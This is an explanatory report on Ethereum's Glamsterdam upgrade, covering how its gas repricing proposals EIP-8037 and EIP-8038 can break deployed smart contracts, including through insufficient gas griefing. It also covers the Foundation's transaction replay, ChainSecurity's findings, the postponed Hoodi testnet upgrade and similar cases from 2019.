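# The message board for AI agents checking Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade

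## Ethereum, gas and the Glamsterdam upgrade

In October 2026, a researcher at Ethlabs and another at the Ethereum Foundation found that they were both running AI agents to look for programs on the Ethereum network that a coming upgrade, Glamsterdam, would break. They set up a shared repository on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, as a message board where their agents could coordinate.

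Ethereum is a public network of computers, or nodes, that keep one shared record of accounts and balances and run programs against it. Its currency is ether (ETH). No company owns the network. The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit, funds and coordinates much of the work on it. About 60 researchers and engineers belong to the Foundation's Protocol cluster, according to posts collected in its *Research & Development* pages. Ethlabs is a separate organisation whose researchers also work on Ethereum. ChainSecurity is a company that audits programs on Ethereum for faults, and it found several programs that Glamsterdam would leave vulnerable.

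An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps. The agents in this case read program code, suggest where it may be faulty and write tests to check. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) compared an agent to a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something crashes. A fuzzer returns the crash and a trace of where it happened, while an agent returns a written account of the supposed fault, a suggested severity and often a demonstration that a person can run against the real code.

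### Contracts and gas

These programs are called smart contracts. Each has its own address on Ethereum, can hold money, and runs when a transaction calls it. One contract might hold the pooled deposits of a lending service. Another might be a shared wallet that pays out only when three of its five owners have signed.

Ethereum has no operation for editing a contract's code in place. Developers who want to be able to make repairs usually deploy a front contract, which holds the money and passes every call along to a second contract containing the program. To change the program, they deploy a new second contract and point the front one at it. Many contracts lack this arrangement, often on purpose, because anyone who can replace the code can also install code that takes the deposits. Users of an unchangeable contract know that its terms will stay the same, but nobody can fix a mistake in it,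 and some of these contracts have been running for years.

Every full node reruns every contract call to check the result, so Ethereum has to charge for that work, which it measures in units called gas. Under the rules before Glamsterdam, adding two numbers costs 3 gas, while writing a value into an empty storage slot costs at least 20,000. A plain transfer of ETH between accounts costs 21,000. The transaction's sender pays for the gas in ETH, at a price per unit that changes with demand.

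The sender also sets a gas limit, the most gas the transaction may use. If the transaction needs less, the sender keeps the difference. If it needs more, execution stops when the gas runs out, and Ethereum undoes every change the transaction made. The sender still pays, because the nodes did the work.

Contracts often call other contracts, passing on part of their remaining gas. If the inner call runs out, Ethereum undoes only that call's changes, and the calling contract receives a failure signal and keeps the gas it held back. Depending on their code, some contracts then abort the whole transaction, while others continue, which is sensible in a batch of payments where one bad recipient shouldn't block the rest. A transaction can therefore succeed even though a call inside it failed, and the amount of gas that reaches each call affects how a contract behaves.

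### How Ethereum changes its rules

The network's rules set the gas cost of each operation. All nodes must apply the same costs, or they would get different results for which transactions ran out of gas, and soon have different records of who owns what. Changing the costs requires a hard fork, a rule change that every node must adopt at the same moment. A node that keeps the old rules after that falls out of sync with the rest of the network.

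A hard fork starts as a set of Ethereum Improvement Proposals (EIPs), numbered documents that each specify one change. A separate document, *EIP-7773* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2024), lists the candidates for Glamsterdam as proposed, considered, declined or scheduled for inclusion. Twenty EIPs are scheduled, not counting a handful that concern only how nodes exchange data.

Client teams then turn the EIPs into software. Each node runs two programs, an execution client that processes transactions and a consensus client that agrees with other nodes on which blocks of transactions count and in what order. The Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing the Platåberget Testnet* (2026) lists seven execution clients and six consensus clients. Their developers mostly work for different companies, according to the *Soldøgn Interop Recap* by Sigma Prime, which makes the consensus client Lighthouse. Because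 there are several clients, a bug in one doesn't necessarily bring down the whole network. But several teams must write each change separately, and their versions must agree on gas use down to the last unit.

Developers decide what goes into the upgrade on the All Core Developers calls, which are held weekly (Nixo, 2025, *Checkpoint #6*). The execution layer, the consensus layer and testing each have separate calls. Developers make decisions by rough agreement, without a formal vote. *ACD After Hours* (Kim, 2026) records in its minutes of one execution call that developers added an EIP to Glamsterdam to clear up an edge case in an old operation, then decided it was too late in the process to consider ways of stopping people from using that operation at all.

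About once a year, the Foundation also brings the teams together in person. *Soldøgn Interop Recap* (Beiko, 2026) reports that just over 100 contributors met in Svalbard at the end of April 2026 to work on Glamsterdam. Among other changes, they agreed on a fixed price for storing data. The draft had tied that price to block size, which would have required a separate round of tests for each range of sizes. The teams still had to settle the final numbers in their weekly calls.

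Developers then test the new rules on devnets, which are small, short-lived networks of their own. Next they use testnets, public copies of Ethereum where the coins have no value. For Glamsterdam, the order was Platåberget, Sepolia, Hoodi and finally mainnet, the real Ethereum.

Platåberget is a testnet that the Ethereum Foundation set up to run for a few months, so that outsiders could try the new rules early and find out what broke. It adopted them on 20 August 2026. Sepolia and Hoodi are longer-lived testnets. Application developers mostly use Sepolia, while Hoodi is for testing the software of validators, the participants who lock up ETH as security and take turns proposing blocks. Sepolia adopted the new rules on 6 October. The Ethereum Foundation announced that Hoodi will follow on 15 December, after a postponement over the contracts that the new gas rules would affect. In July, Kim's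 *Glamsterdam Nears Final Devnet Launch* had tentatively scheduled Hoodi for 8 September and mainnet for 8 October.

Node operators have to install the new software themselves and must update both clients before activation, as the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* remind them. Client teams first release versions that turn on the new rules only on testnets, then release a later version for mainnet. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) followed the same two steps for Fusaka, the previous upgrade, which went from its first testnet to mainnet in about two months.

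These rehearsals are good at showing whether thirteen clients agree with one another, but less good at catching problems with old contracts. Sepolia and Hoodi run the same kind of software as mainnet but have their own accounts and contracts, so a contract that exists only on mainnet isn't tested unless somebody deploys a copy and tries it.

### What Glamsterdam contains

The name Glamsterdam combines Amsterdam, the execution half of the upgrade, and Gloas, the consensus half. Developers had chosen the upgrade's two main features, or headliners, by October 2025.

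One change is enshrined proposer-builder separation. Every twelve seconds, Ethereum gives one validator the right to propose a block. Most validators leave choosing and ordering the transactions to specialist builders, who pay them for the right to do it. That trade currently runs through outside intermediaries that both sides have to trust. Glamsterdam moves it into Ethereum's own rules. It also sets separate deadlines for the proposal and the block's contents. This gives the contents about 9 seconds to spread across the network instead of 2, according to *Glamsterdam*, the guide on Ethereum's public website.

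The other headliner is the block-level access list. Today a node has to run a transaction to determine which accounts and stored values it touches, so it has to work through a block more or less in sequence. Under Glamsterdam, each block comes with a list of everything its transactions touch and the resulting values. A node can then fetch the data in advance and run transactions in parallel when they don't overlap.

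Alongside the headliners, Glamsterdam includes a set of changes to gas costs, which are what put existing contracts at risk. *EIP-8007* (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025) describes their aim as bringing gas costs into line with one another, so that a few underpriced operations don't limit the whole network's capacity. The two most important changes here are EIP-8037, which raises the cost of creating new data and meters it separately, and EIP-8038, which raises the cost of accessing existing data. The upgrade also includes smaller changes, such as raising the maximum contract size from 24 to 64 KiB.

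### Why bigger blocks call for dearer storage

These changes are meant to fit more into each block. Ethereum caps the total gas that the transactions in one block may use. This cap, called the block gas limit, is separate from the limit that a sender sets on a single transaction. The block gas limit was 60 million in May 2026, and developers plan to raise it to 200 million after Glamsterdam. A plain transfer uses 21,000 gas, so a block could then hold about 9,500 of them, up from about 2,850.

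Validators set the block gas limit by moving it slightly with each block they propose, so the hard fork itself doesn't raise it to 200 million. That figure is a design target, as The Defiant pointed out. In the spring it was uncertain whether the network could go that high. Kim reported that tests had shown blocks above 193 million gas could break a consensus-layer limit on validator deposits, and developers were discussing a cap on deposits to avoid this. The plan for Hoodi is nonetheless to go to 200 million when it forks.

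More gas per block allows more computation and more stored data. A node finishes the computation when it processes the block, so clients can take on more in each block if they get faster and have longer to work, as the two headliners allow. But every full node must keep the stored data indefinitely. This data, called the state, consists of accounts, balances, contract code and the values that contracts save. If the gas charged for each operation stayed the same, blocks with 3.3 times the gas could add 3.3 times as much data to the state every twelve seconds. The state would outgrow ordinary hardware sooner, and looking things up in it would get slower.

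Developers could avoid this by leaving the block gas limit where it is, but that would also hold back computing, which has room to grow. EIP-8037 instead raises the price only of new state, the part that accumulates. It sets a fixed charge for each byte, aimed at growth of 120 GiB a year, as *Glamsterdam* explains. With a block every twelve seconds, that is about 48 KiB of new state per block. The fixed charge also removes an old inconsistency, since deploying a contract has been much cheaper per byte than filling storage slots.

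Beiko presented the 200 million figure as depending on three changes: more time for execution, faster clients made possible by access lists, and the higher gas cost of adding state under EIP-8037. EIP-8037 is therefore hard to remove on its own, because developers would then have to settle for smaller blocks, accept faster state growth, or find another way to slow it.

Sending ETH to an existing account will still cost 21,000 gas. Sending it to an address that nobody has used before creates an account, and the sender will also have to pay for the bytes of state this adds. Plenty of software hardcodes 21,000 as the gas limit for any transfer. In *Glamsterdam and eth_estimateGas*, Chatwin (2026) examined how a wallet with this limit would behave under the new rules. Its transfers to existing accounts go through as before, but when it sends ETH to a new account, the network includes the transaction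 in a block and charges the sender without delivering the ETH.

In its August announcement of Platåberget, the Ethereum Foundation warned developers about this class of error and named wallets, indexers and gas estimators as the tools to check. Wallet makers can release a new version, but a contract may have the same kind of number fixed in its code, and the number can't be changed if the contract's author left no way to replace that code.

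## How the new gas rules can break existing contracts

Glamsterdam can cause problems for contracts that have gas numbers written into their code, and for contracts whose developers relied, often without noticing, on the way gas had always behaved. EIP-8038 mostly changes how much gas operations require, while EIP-8037 also changes how gas moves between contracts.

### The price of a byte

Silva, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *EIP-8037*, set the price of new state at 1,530 gas per byte. They worked backwards from the growth they were willing to accept. Taking a block gas limit of 150 million as their reference, they assumed that new state would use half of it on average. Ethereum produces 2,628,000 blocks a year, so the gas spent on new state in a year would be:

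75,000,000 × 2,628,000 ≈ 197 trillion

The growth target of 120 GiB is about 129 billion bytes. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1,530.

The target therefore applies to a smaller block than developers now plan. At 200 million gas, the same price would allow growth of about 160 GiB a year, still well below the about 387 GiB that Silva and colleagues projected for blocks of that size at the old prices.

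Each charge is the number of bytes added multiplied by 1,530 gas. A storage slot, the unit in which contracts save values, takes up 64 bytes, 32 for its key and 32 for the value. Filling an empty one therefore costs 97,920 gas, up from 20,000. A new account takes up 120 bytes and costs 183,600 gas, up from 25,000. Deploying a contract of 24 KiB, the old maximum size, goes from about 4.9 million gas to 37.8 million.

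### One gas limit, two budgets

That last figure creates a problem, because an existing rule caps every transaction at 16,777,216 gas. If the cap still applied to all gas, nobody could deploy a contract larger than about 7.5 kB. Silva and colleagues avoid this by metering two kinds of gas. State gas covers new state, and execution gas covers everything else. Senders pay for both, but the old cap now applies only to execution gas. Each block has a separate count for each kind and is full when either count reaches the block gas limit.

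A transaction still carries only one gas limit, however, so the client has to divide it. It does this in three steps:

1. It subtracts the transaction's intrinsic cost, which covers things like the signature and the attached data and falls due before any contract code runs.
2. It puts what remains into the ordinary gas budget, up to the cap of 16,777,216 less the intrinsic cost.
3. It puts anything above that into a reservoir, which can pay only for new state.

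If a sender sets a limit of 20 million, 3,222,784 gas goes into the reservoir. The reservoir is empty at a limit of 1 million, as it is for any transaction valid under the present rules, since those can't exceed the cap. Charges for new state use the reservoir first and then the ordinary budget, so in most transactions they will come out of the same gas as everything else.

Contracts can check how much gas they have left with the GAS instruction, which is written `gasleft()` in Solidity, the main language for writing contracts. Under EIP-8037, it returns only the gas left in the ordinary budget. In the example with a limit of 20 million, a contract can spend the 3.2 million in the reservoir but cannot read that amount. When one contract calls another, it passes on the whole reservoir, whatever limit it sets on ordinary gas.

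### What comes back when a call fails

A call can fail in two ways, and Ethereum undoes the call's changes in both cases. A call reverts when its code reaches an instruction to cancel the call, for example because the caller lacks permission, and the caller gets the unspent gas back. A call halts when it hits an error that the code doesn't handle, most often running out of gas, and the caller loses all the gas it passed to the call.

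Before Glamsterdam, gas that a call had spent on storage was not returned if the call failed, even though the storage disappeared. Under EIP-8037, the client returns state gas after a failure, because the charge is for keeping data indefinitely and a failed call leaves no data to keep.

In a transaction with no reservoir, a call that fills one empty storage slot uses 97,920 state gas from its ordinary budget. If the call then reverts, the client restores that amount and returns it to the caller along with any gas the call hadn't spent. Under the old rules, the caller would have lost the 20,000 gas used to fill the slot.

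If the same call halts instead, it loses the restored gas along with the rest of its ordinary budget. Only the reservoir is kept, at the level it had when the call began.

The charge for creating an account works differently again, because it comes out of the caller's gas just before the inner call starts. It applies when a contract sends ETH to an unused address or deploys another contract at one. If the inner call fails, even by running out of gas, the caller gets the 183,600 gas back.

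Most of the difficulty with EIP-8037 comes from returning state gas in the middle of a transaction, when the contract that receives it can use it immediately. Ethereum's older refunds, such as the one for clearing a storage slot, accumulate in a separate counter and are capped at a fifth of the gas used. They reach the sender only after the transaction has finished, so no contract can spend them while it runs.

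### Dearer reads and writes

Developers last changed the gas charges for reading and writing state in April 2021, and the state is much larger now. Silva, Ng and Dietrichs (2025) based the new charges in *EIP-8038* on timings. They had each execution client process artificial blocks that repeat a single operation many times, using a copy of the state as large as mainnet's in March 2026. They then converted time into gas at 75 million gas per second, generally using the slowest client's timing unless its developers could speed it up.

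An operation can now be charged gas for reaching an account or storage slot, for writing to it, and for creating it if it is new. The charge for reaching an item depends on whether the transaction has already touched it. The first touch is "cold", since the node may have to fetch the data from disk. Later touches are "warm" and use 100 gas.

The table shows how this affects some common operations when they first touch an account or storage slot. EIP-8037's charge for new state is in a separate column.

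| Operation by a contract | Gas before | Execution gas after | State gas after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Read a storage slot | 2,100 | 2,100 | 0 |
| Change a value in a used slot | 5,000 | 12,100 | 0 |
| Fill an empty slot | 22,100 | 12,100 | 97,920 |
| Look up another account's balance | 2,600 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Send ETH to an existing account | 11,600 | 14,300 | 0 |
| Send ETH to a new account | 36,600 | 14,300 | 183,600 |

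Reading barely changes. Writing is where the money goes: the write part of a storage change rises from about 2,800 gas to 10,000. For an empty slot, the old sum was 2,100 for the first touch plus 20,000 for filling it, or 22,100. The new one is:

2,100 + 10,000 + 97,920 = 110,020

This is almost exactly five times as much, even though the execution part alone falls by 10,000. That drop matters for contracts with fixed limits on their calls, as explained below.

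A plain ETH transfer between existing accounts still uses 21,000 gas. EIP-2780, a companion proposal on which EIP-8037 depends, splits the old flat charge into 12,000 gas for the transaction itself, 6,000 for moving the ETH, and 3,000 for accessing the recipient's account. If that account doesn't exist yet, creating it adds 183,600 gas, for a total of 204,600.

### How a contract recognises a starved call

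Higher gas charges mostly cause visible failures, where a transaction runs out of gas and the sender tries again with more. More serious problems arise when returned gas combines with an older rule about calls.

Under EIP-150, a contract that calls another can pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas, even if its code is written to forward all of it. This limits how deep a chain of calls can go, because each contract has less gas to pass on than the one before. It also leaves the caller with a little gas when the inner call runs out.

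That small remainder makes insufficient gas griefing possible. *What Is Gas Griefing?* describes this as supplying enough gas for the outer contract to finish but too little for the call inside it. Contracts that continue without checking whether the inner call succeeded are the most exposed.

The textbook case is a relay contract. A user signs an instruction, and anyone may submit it to the relay, which marks it as used so that nobody can submit it again, then makes the call the user wanted. If the submitter supplies too little gas, the call fails, but the relay may still finish. The instruction is then used up without having any effect. People call this griefing because the submitter needn't gain anything by it.

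A relay can't abort whenever the inner call fails, because some instructions fail for legitimate reasons and the contract may need to record the failure and continue. The failure signal doesn't show whether the call failed for such a reason or because someone supplied too little gas. At least under the old rules, the relay can determine this by checking how much gas is left.

Suppose the user's instruction asks for *g* gas, and the relay holds *G* just before the call. The inner call receives *g* or 63*G*/64, whichever is smaller. If it receives less than *g*, then 63*G*/64 is less than *g*, so *G*/64 is less than *g*/63. If the call then runs out of gas, the relay has only the *G*/64 it kept. The relay can therefore check its remaining gas after a failure and abort the whole transaction if it has less than *g*/63. The instruction then stays unused, and somebody can submit it again with more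 gas.

Other contracts have no such check but were safe because the old gas rules happened to protect them, perhaps without their authors realizing it. Suppose a contract has 640,000 gas before a call and keeps 10,000. If the inner call uses up the rest, the contract has only that 10,000 to record the failure. Filling an empty storage slot used to take 22,100 gas, so the contract would run out too, and Ethereum would undo everything.

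### How returned gas makes a failure permanent

Both kinds of protection depend on the caller having very little gas after a starved call. EIP-8037 removes that guarantee. A caller that spent gas to create an account has its 1/64 plus the 183,600 gas that came back. It can have even more if the call it made filled storage slots and then reverted after a deeper call ran out of gas, because the state gas for those slots also returns to the caller.

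ChainSecurity, whose findings led developers to postpone the Hoodi test, argued that gas returned after a failure can let a contract continue where it previously would have stopped. The contract may then have enough gas to finish and permanently record the failure, even if the only cause was the amount of gas supplied. Under the old rules, the transaction would have been undone and could have been tried again.

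The higher gas costs partly counteract this. Recording a failure in an empty slot now takes 110,020 gas, which the extra gas may not cover. But many contracts record an outcome by changing a slot they already use, which takes only 12,100 gas.

ChainSecurity noted that some safeguards still work, and the EIP's rules make it fairly clear which kinds should. A contract that aborts whenever an inner call fails never records the failure, so returned gas makes no difference to it. A contract that checks before the call whether it has enough gas for the inner call is also safer than one that checks afterwards, because its check doesn't depend on how much gas is returned.

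The earlier check still needs the right threshold. If the call creates an account, the client takes the 183,600 gas from the caller before working out the 63/64 share, up from 25,000 under the old rules. A threshold that left just enough room for the old charge would now let through a call with too little gas.

A contract is at risk in this way only if it continues after a failed call, treats the outcome as final, and makes calls in which someone pays for new state. Many contracts do none of these things.

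### Other assumptions in old code

Marius van der Wijden wrote on the Ethereum Foundation's blog on 6 November 2026 that the projects ChainSecurity had found relied on invariants that the two EIPs would break. An invariant is a property that a contract's developer assumed would always hold. A Foundation repository lists eight such assumptions, with examples and prompts that help teams compare them with their own code, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Urges Developers and Auditors to Review Glamsterdam Gas Assumptions* (2026). The cases below come from the EIPs and from the Foundation's August guidance for contract developers.

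The simplest assumption the new rules can break is that a contract's remaining gas only goes down. Contracts often measure how much work they have done by reading their remaining gas before and after it and taking the difference. They may use the result to decide how much to reimburse somebody. Silva and colleagues give an example where this fails. A contract writes to an empty slot, reads its gas, clears the slot and reads its gas again. Clearing the slot returns the 97,920 gas and costs only 100, so the second reading is about 97,800 higher than the first.

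The contract then subtracts a larger number from a smaller one. Most modern contracts use checked arithmetic, so they abort. Without that protection, the result wraps around to an enormous number, like an old car's odometer running backwards past zero.

EIP-8037 also makes this possible across calls. If one contract fills a storage slot and a later call clears it, a contract that measures the gas used by the later call can get a negative result. No call can cause this today, and measuring a call this way is more common than measuring work inside a single contract. Silva and colleagues acknowledge in the EIP that nobody can fix the contracts already deployed with such metering.

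The reservoir distorts the same measurements in the other direction. When it covers the gas for new storage, the gas reading doesn't fall by that amount, so the measurement understates the gas used. This causes problems for protocols that bundle several users' operations into one transaction and bill each user by the difference between two readings. All the operations share one reservoir, so state gas returned by one user's operation can cover another's without showing up in either measurement. The EIP requires such protocols to account for state gas separately.

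#### Fixed amounts of gas in calls

A contract can limit the gas that it passes to a call, and many contracts have that limit fixed in their code. Suppose a contract allows 30,000 gas for a call that fills one empty slot. At the old price of 22,100, this left 7,900 for the rest of the call. At the new price of 110,020, the call fails, at least in a transaction with an empty reservoir.

Sending the transaction with more gas doesn't usually help, because the 30,000 limit is written into the contract. But if the sender sets the transaction's gas limit far enough above the 16.8 million cap, a reservoir covers the 97,920 of state gas. The call then needs only 12,100 from its ordinary budget, which fits within the 30,000. The same call can therefore fail or succeed depending on the gas limit the sender chose for the whole transaction. A fixed limit also no longer restricts all the gas another contract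 can use, since that contract can draw on the reservoir to create state.

#### The 2,300-gas stipend

When a contract sends ETH, Ethereum adds 2,300 gas, called the stipend, for any code that the recipient runs on arrival. Solidity's `transfer` and `send` functions pass on only this stipend. It was meant to let the recipient log the payment but not do anything dangerous, such as calling back into the sender before the sender has finished running.

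EIP-8038 leaves the stipend at 2,300 gas, although some operations now need somewhat more gas. One cold read of a storage slot uses 2,100 of the stipend. A warm query of another contract's code size goes from 100 gas to 200, because the node has to make two database reads. A recipient that does both used to need 2,200 gas and now needs the entire 2,300, which leaves nothing for any other instruction.

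The new rules do less damage to the stipend's protective purpose. Ethereum already blocks a contract from writing to storage when it has 2,300 gas or less, and EIP-8037 doesn't count the reservoir in that check. The recipient of a simple payment therefore still can't change storage, even when the reservoir is large.

#### Transactions signed in advance

People sometimes sign a transaction to broadcast later. The signature covers the gas limit, so raising the limit requires signing it again. That may be impossible if the key no longer exists or if the arrangement depends on nobody having it.

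Silva and colleagues discuss the effect on factories, small contracts that developers use to deploy other contracts at predictable addresses. Developers put some of these factories on each new network by broadcasting a well-known presigned transaction. One such transaction has a limit of 100,000 gas, but creating the factory's account would take 183,600 gas under the new rules, not counting its code, so the transaction can't succeed. Mainnet already has the factories, so it isn't affected. New networks that start with the Glamsterdam rules will need newly signed transactions or will have to include the factories from the beginning.

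#### What old transactions can show

The Ethereum Foundation replayed historical mainnet transactions under the new prices to find out how common these problems are. Its report, *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026), sorts the results into four groups. The large majority of transactions ran exactly as before. Others succeeded but used a different amount of gas or differed in some other detail. A third group, which accounted for most of the problems the replay flagged, ran out of gas at the original limit but finished with a higher one.

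The last group failed even with a much higher gas limit. The contracts involved typically relied on the stipend, on fixed amounts of gas in calls, on presigned transactions, or on code that branches on how much gas remains. The Foundation advised developers to review any such code even if the replay hadn't flagged their contract.

That was sensible advice, because a replay tests only transactions that people actually sent. It is good at finding ordinary uses that will stop working, but it can miss gas griefing, in which someone chooses a gas limit that makes an inner call fail. Under the old rules, there was no reason to try this on a contract where the whole transaction would simply have failed. Years of a contract's transactions could therefore replay without a problem, and the contract could still record a false failure the first time someone deliberately supplies the wrong amount of gas.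 Finding that kind of fault requires reading the code and working out what would happen.

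## How the risk was found and the test upgrade postponed

The Ethereum Foundation published its replay of old transactions on 24 August 2026, four days after Platåberget adopted the new gas rules. Seven weeks later, ChainSecurity reported a kind of fault that a replay is poorly suited to catching. Nine days after that, the Foundation announced that the Hoodi upgrade had been postponed.

### The August replay

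Ethereum's transactions and contract code are public, so the Foundation could rerun old transactions under the new prices without help from the people who wrote the contracts. It sorted the transactions into four groups, ranging from those that ran exactly as before to those that failed even with a much higher gas limit, which it called potentially broken.

The Ethereum Foundation also put the results into a public search tool. A developer can paste in a contract's address and see each way the contract fails and the price change responsible. If a contract only needs more gas, its developers can leave the code alone and raise the limit that their website or server suggests to users. If it is potentially broken, they have to examine the calls that the tool flags and test a repair, which they could do on Platåberget. The Foundation had also compiled a report on the most affected projects and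 begun contacting them directly.

The study concluded that the large majority of contracts would be unaffected. Its announcement doesn't include how many transactions the researchers replayed or what period they came from, so the size of that majority is hard to estimate. The method also tests busy contracts much more thoroughly than quiet ones. An exchange contract used thousands of times a day has plenty of transactions to replay, while a contract that holds deposits for years and pays out once may have hardly any. Most transactions could therefore run as before while many quiet contracts remained largely untested.

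A week earlier, the Ethereum Foundation had warned the makers of wallets and similar tools that the repricing was "the class of change most likely to catch downstream tooling off guard". Mistakes in such tools tend to show up quickly as failed transactions. According to the August study, ordinary users didn't need to do anything, because updated wallets would handle the changes. The public advice at that point was mainly about transactions that would visibly stop working, most of which could be fixed with more gas.

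### What past transactions leave out

Wallets usually estimate the gas needed before their users sign, so the historical record is mostly transactions with enough gas, while insufficient gas griefing depends on transactions with too little.

A hypothetical contract pays a reward by calling the winner's own contract, then marks the reward as settled whether or not that call worked. It is one of the contracts that only the old gas rules protected. Somebody once claimed a reward from it with a limit of 500,000 gas, which is enough under both sets of rules.

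| Gas limit | Old rules | Glamsterdam rules | Would a replay try it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000, as originally sent | Winner gets the reward | Winner gets the reward | Yes |
| A higher limit | Winner gets the reward | Winner gets the reward | Only after a failure at 500,000 |
| A limit that starves the inner call | Ethereum undoes everything, and the claim stays open | Contract marks the reward as settled, and the winner gets nothing | No |

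The Foundation's method tries each transaction at the gas limit its sender chose and, if it runs out of gas, at a higher one. The danger in this example lies at a lower limit. Replaying more transactions of the same kind wouldn't reveal the danger, because each would again have enough gas.

Some people send too little gas by accident, so the record may contain a few starved calls. Under the old rules, a transaction like the one in the last row failed completely. Under the new rules, it counts as a success because the contract runs to the end and saves its changes. The Foundation's four groups have no obvious place for a transaction that used to fail and now succeeds. Somebody would have to check what the contract saved to see that this success was a fault.

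The Foundation advises developers to review gas-related code even in unlisted contracts. This advice covers contracts that explicitly check for calls given too little gas, but not the contract in the example, whose code may contain no gas number or gas check to review.

### Sepolia and ChainSecurity's thirteen examples

On 28 September, the Ethereum Foundation announced that Sepolia would adopt Glamsterdam on 6 October. It hadn't yet chosen dates for Hoodi or mainnet. The upgrade gave application developers a long-lived network on which to test their own contracts under the new rules, but what they learned depended on what they tested. A team that deploys a copy of its contract and tests the usual deposits and withdrawals learns roughly what a replay would have shown. To find a call that runs short of gas, the team has to think of supplying too little. If a contract's developers have moved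 on, there may be nobody to deploy a copy.

ChainSecurity published its report on 13 October, a week after Sepolia's upgrade. The report described what the company called "13 real-world examples" of affected contracts, without naming them. Van der Wijden later wrote on the Ethereum Foundation's blog that ChainSecurity had found the projects while Glamsterdam was being tested on testnets. Sepolia's upgrade alone is unlikely to have exposed these contracts unless somebody had deployed copies there.

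Unlike an ordinary bug, which attackers can exploit as soon as the details are public, these faults would make the contracts vulnerable only when mainnet adopted the new rules. No date had been set for that, so ChainSecurity could explain the general mechanism in public while developers still had time to change the upgrade or warn the contracts' owners.

Publishing the names would have been riskier, because if nobody can change a contract's code, an attacker could prepare in advance and wait for the fork. But keeping them secret meant that readers couldn't check how much money was involved, or whether the consequences would be serious in each case. The thirteen examples show that the problem affects real contracts, but not how common it is, because the number of examples in a report depends on how wide the search was and how many of the results were included. The two researchers' AI agents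 had the job of finding more.

ChainSecurity, which has audited blockchain projects since 2017, was familiar with the reasons for changing gas prices. It had worked with Ethereum Foundation developers on an earlier problem caused by state growth, and wrote that this growth had led to "a dangerous imbalance between gas and execution costs". EIP-8038 addresses the same concern.

The report came in time partly because the upgrade was running late. Kim's tentative timetable, published in July, scheduled the Sepolia upgrade for 25 August and the mainnet upgrade for 8 October. Sepolia upgraded six weeks later than scheduled. If the July dates had held, the new rules would have been live on mainnet for five days when ChainSecurity published its findings. The company might have looked sooner if the mainnet upgrade had been closer, but the timetable included only devnet launches, client releases and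 network upgrades, with no review of contracts already on mainnet.

### From a new date to a postponement

The Ethereum Foundation initially kept to the schedule. On 16 October, three days after ChainSecurity's report came out, it announced that Hoodi would adopt Glamsterdam on 26 October. Hoodi's block gas limit was to rise to 200 million at the same time, so the test would have combined the new prices with the larger blocks they are meant to make possible.

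On 21 October, the pseudonymous security researcher pcaversaccio asked developers on GitHub to reassess the gas changes. The Foundation published its postponement notice the next day, four days before the planned upgrade. It withdrew the date, the activation instructions and the gas limit increase, and didn't set a new date. Operators needed new guidance because a node that followed the old instructions could have switched to the new rules without the rest of Hoodi.

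The postponement came only one day after pcaversaccio's request, so the request may not have caused it. ChainSecurity's findings had been public for more than a week, and van der Wijden attributed the decision to them. He wrote that developers had decided during the All Core Developers calls not to upgrade Hoodi until they had resolved the issues. When the Ethereum Foundation later announced the new date of 15 December, it also said that the upgrade had been delayed to investigate how EIP-8037 interacts with contracts on mainnet.

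Developers postponed the Hoodi upgrade because Hoodi is the last rehearsal before mainnet, and they were now considering whether to change the rules it would test. Going ahead wouldn't have put anyone's money at risk, since Hoodi's coins have no value. But if they had upgraded Hoodi and then altered EIP-8037, its nodes would have needed another coordinated change, and the first rehearsal would have tested the wrong version. Sepolia was already in that position.

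### Two precedents from 2019

Changes in gas costs had put deployed contracts at risk before, and two of the cases date from 2019.

In January of that year, they were about to activate an upgrade called Constantinople. One of its changes, EIP-1283, cut the gas needed to write to a storage slot from 5,000 to 200 if the same transaction had already changed that slot. Such a write could then fit within the 2,300-gas stipend, which many developers had relied on for protection.

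ChainSecurity demonstrated the risk with a sample contract that split a pot of money between two people. A recipient could use the stipend to change the split halfway through the payout and collect more than their share. The company published its warning on 15 January, about a day before the upgrade was due on mainnet. Developers postponed the upgrade that same day because they couldn't rule out that a contract on the blockchain had the fault. The Foundation reported in its security alert that ChainSecurity and Trail of Bits, another security company, had searched the blockchain and found none. At the end of February, developers activated Constantinople without EIP-1283. A later upgrade restored the cheaper writes, together with the rule that blocks storage writes when a contract has 2,300 gas or less.

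That later upgrade was Istanbul, in December 2019, and it also included EIP-1884, which raised the cost of reading a storage slot from 200 gas to 800. Some contracts read several slots whenever they receive a payment, and those reads no longer fitted within the stipend. EIP-1884 warned about this. The affected contracts included hundreds built with Aragon, a toolkit for running organisations on Ethereum. Developers went ahead with the increase.

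A replay would have been a good way to find the contracts that EIP-1884 broke, because ordinary payments that used to work would have failed in the second run. It would have been much less useful for Constantinople, where the danger came from a sequence of calls that nobody had reason to make under the old prices, so there would have been no past attack to replay. A replay would have the same difficulty finding the problem ChainSecurity warned about in Glamsterdam, because the faulty result appears only when someone behaves in a way that used to be pointless.

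ChainSecurity had stronger evidence in 2026 than in 2019. Before Constantinople, it had a working example but no vulnerable contract on mainnet, whereas for Glamsterdam it had thirteen. It also gave developers more time. Its 2019 warning came a day before the mainnet upgrade, but in 2026 a testnet still had to upgrade before mainnet.

### Whether the analysis came too late

Derek Chiang, a developer who works on smart-contract wallets, criticised the core developers for analysing the effects on existing contracts too late. The dates give his criticism considerable support. According to Beiko's account of the Svalbard meeting, developers had settled EIP-8037's final prices by the beginning of May. The replay study came out almost four months later, when the new rules were already running on a public testnet. Contract owners who learned from the study that their code would break had about six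 weeks until Sepolia's upgrade, compared with the one day they would have had under the July timetable.

The Foundation was working on compatibility. Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam repricings* (2026), the slides for a June meeting, lists three pieces of work in progress: finishing the prices in EIP-8038 and EIP-2780, putting those two proposals on a devnet, and analyzing backward compatibility across the whole set of changes, together with a deeper security review and full benchmarks.

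It made practical sense to leave the compatibility study until the prices were nearly final, because a replay in the spring might have warned contract owners about increases that never happened. The slides show that EIP-8038 and EIP-2780 were still waiting for improvements to client software. The researchers planned to repeat their measurements after those improvements, which could change the results considerably. Another proposal, EIP-7904, would have changed the prices of computation, but developers no longer needed it because block-level access lists had made every operation less work to process than its existing price was based on.

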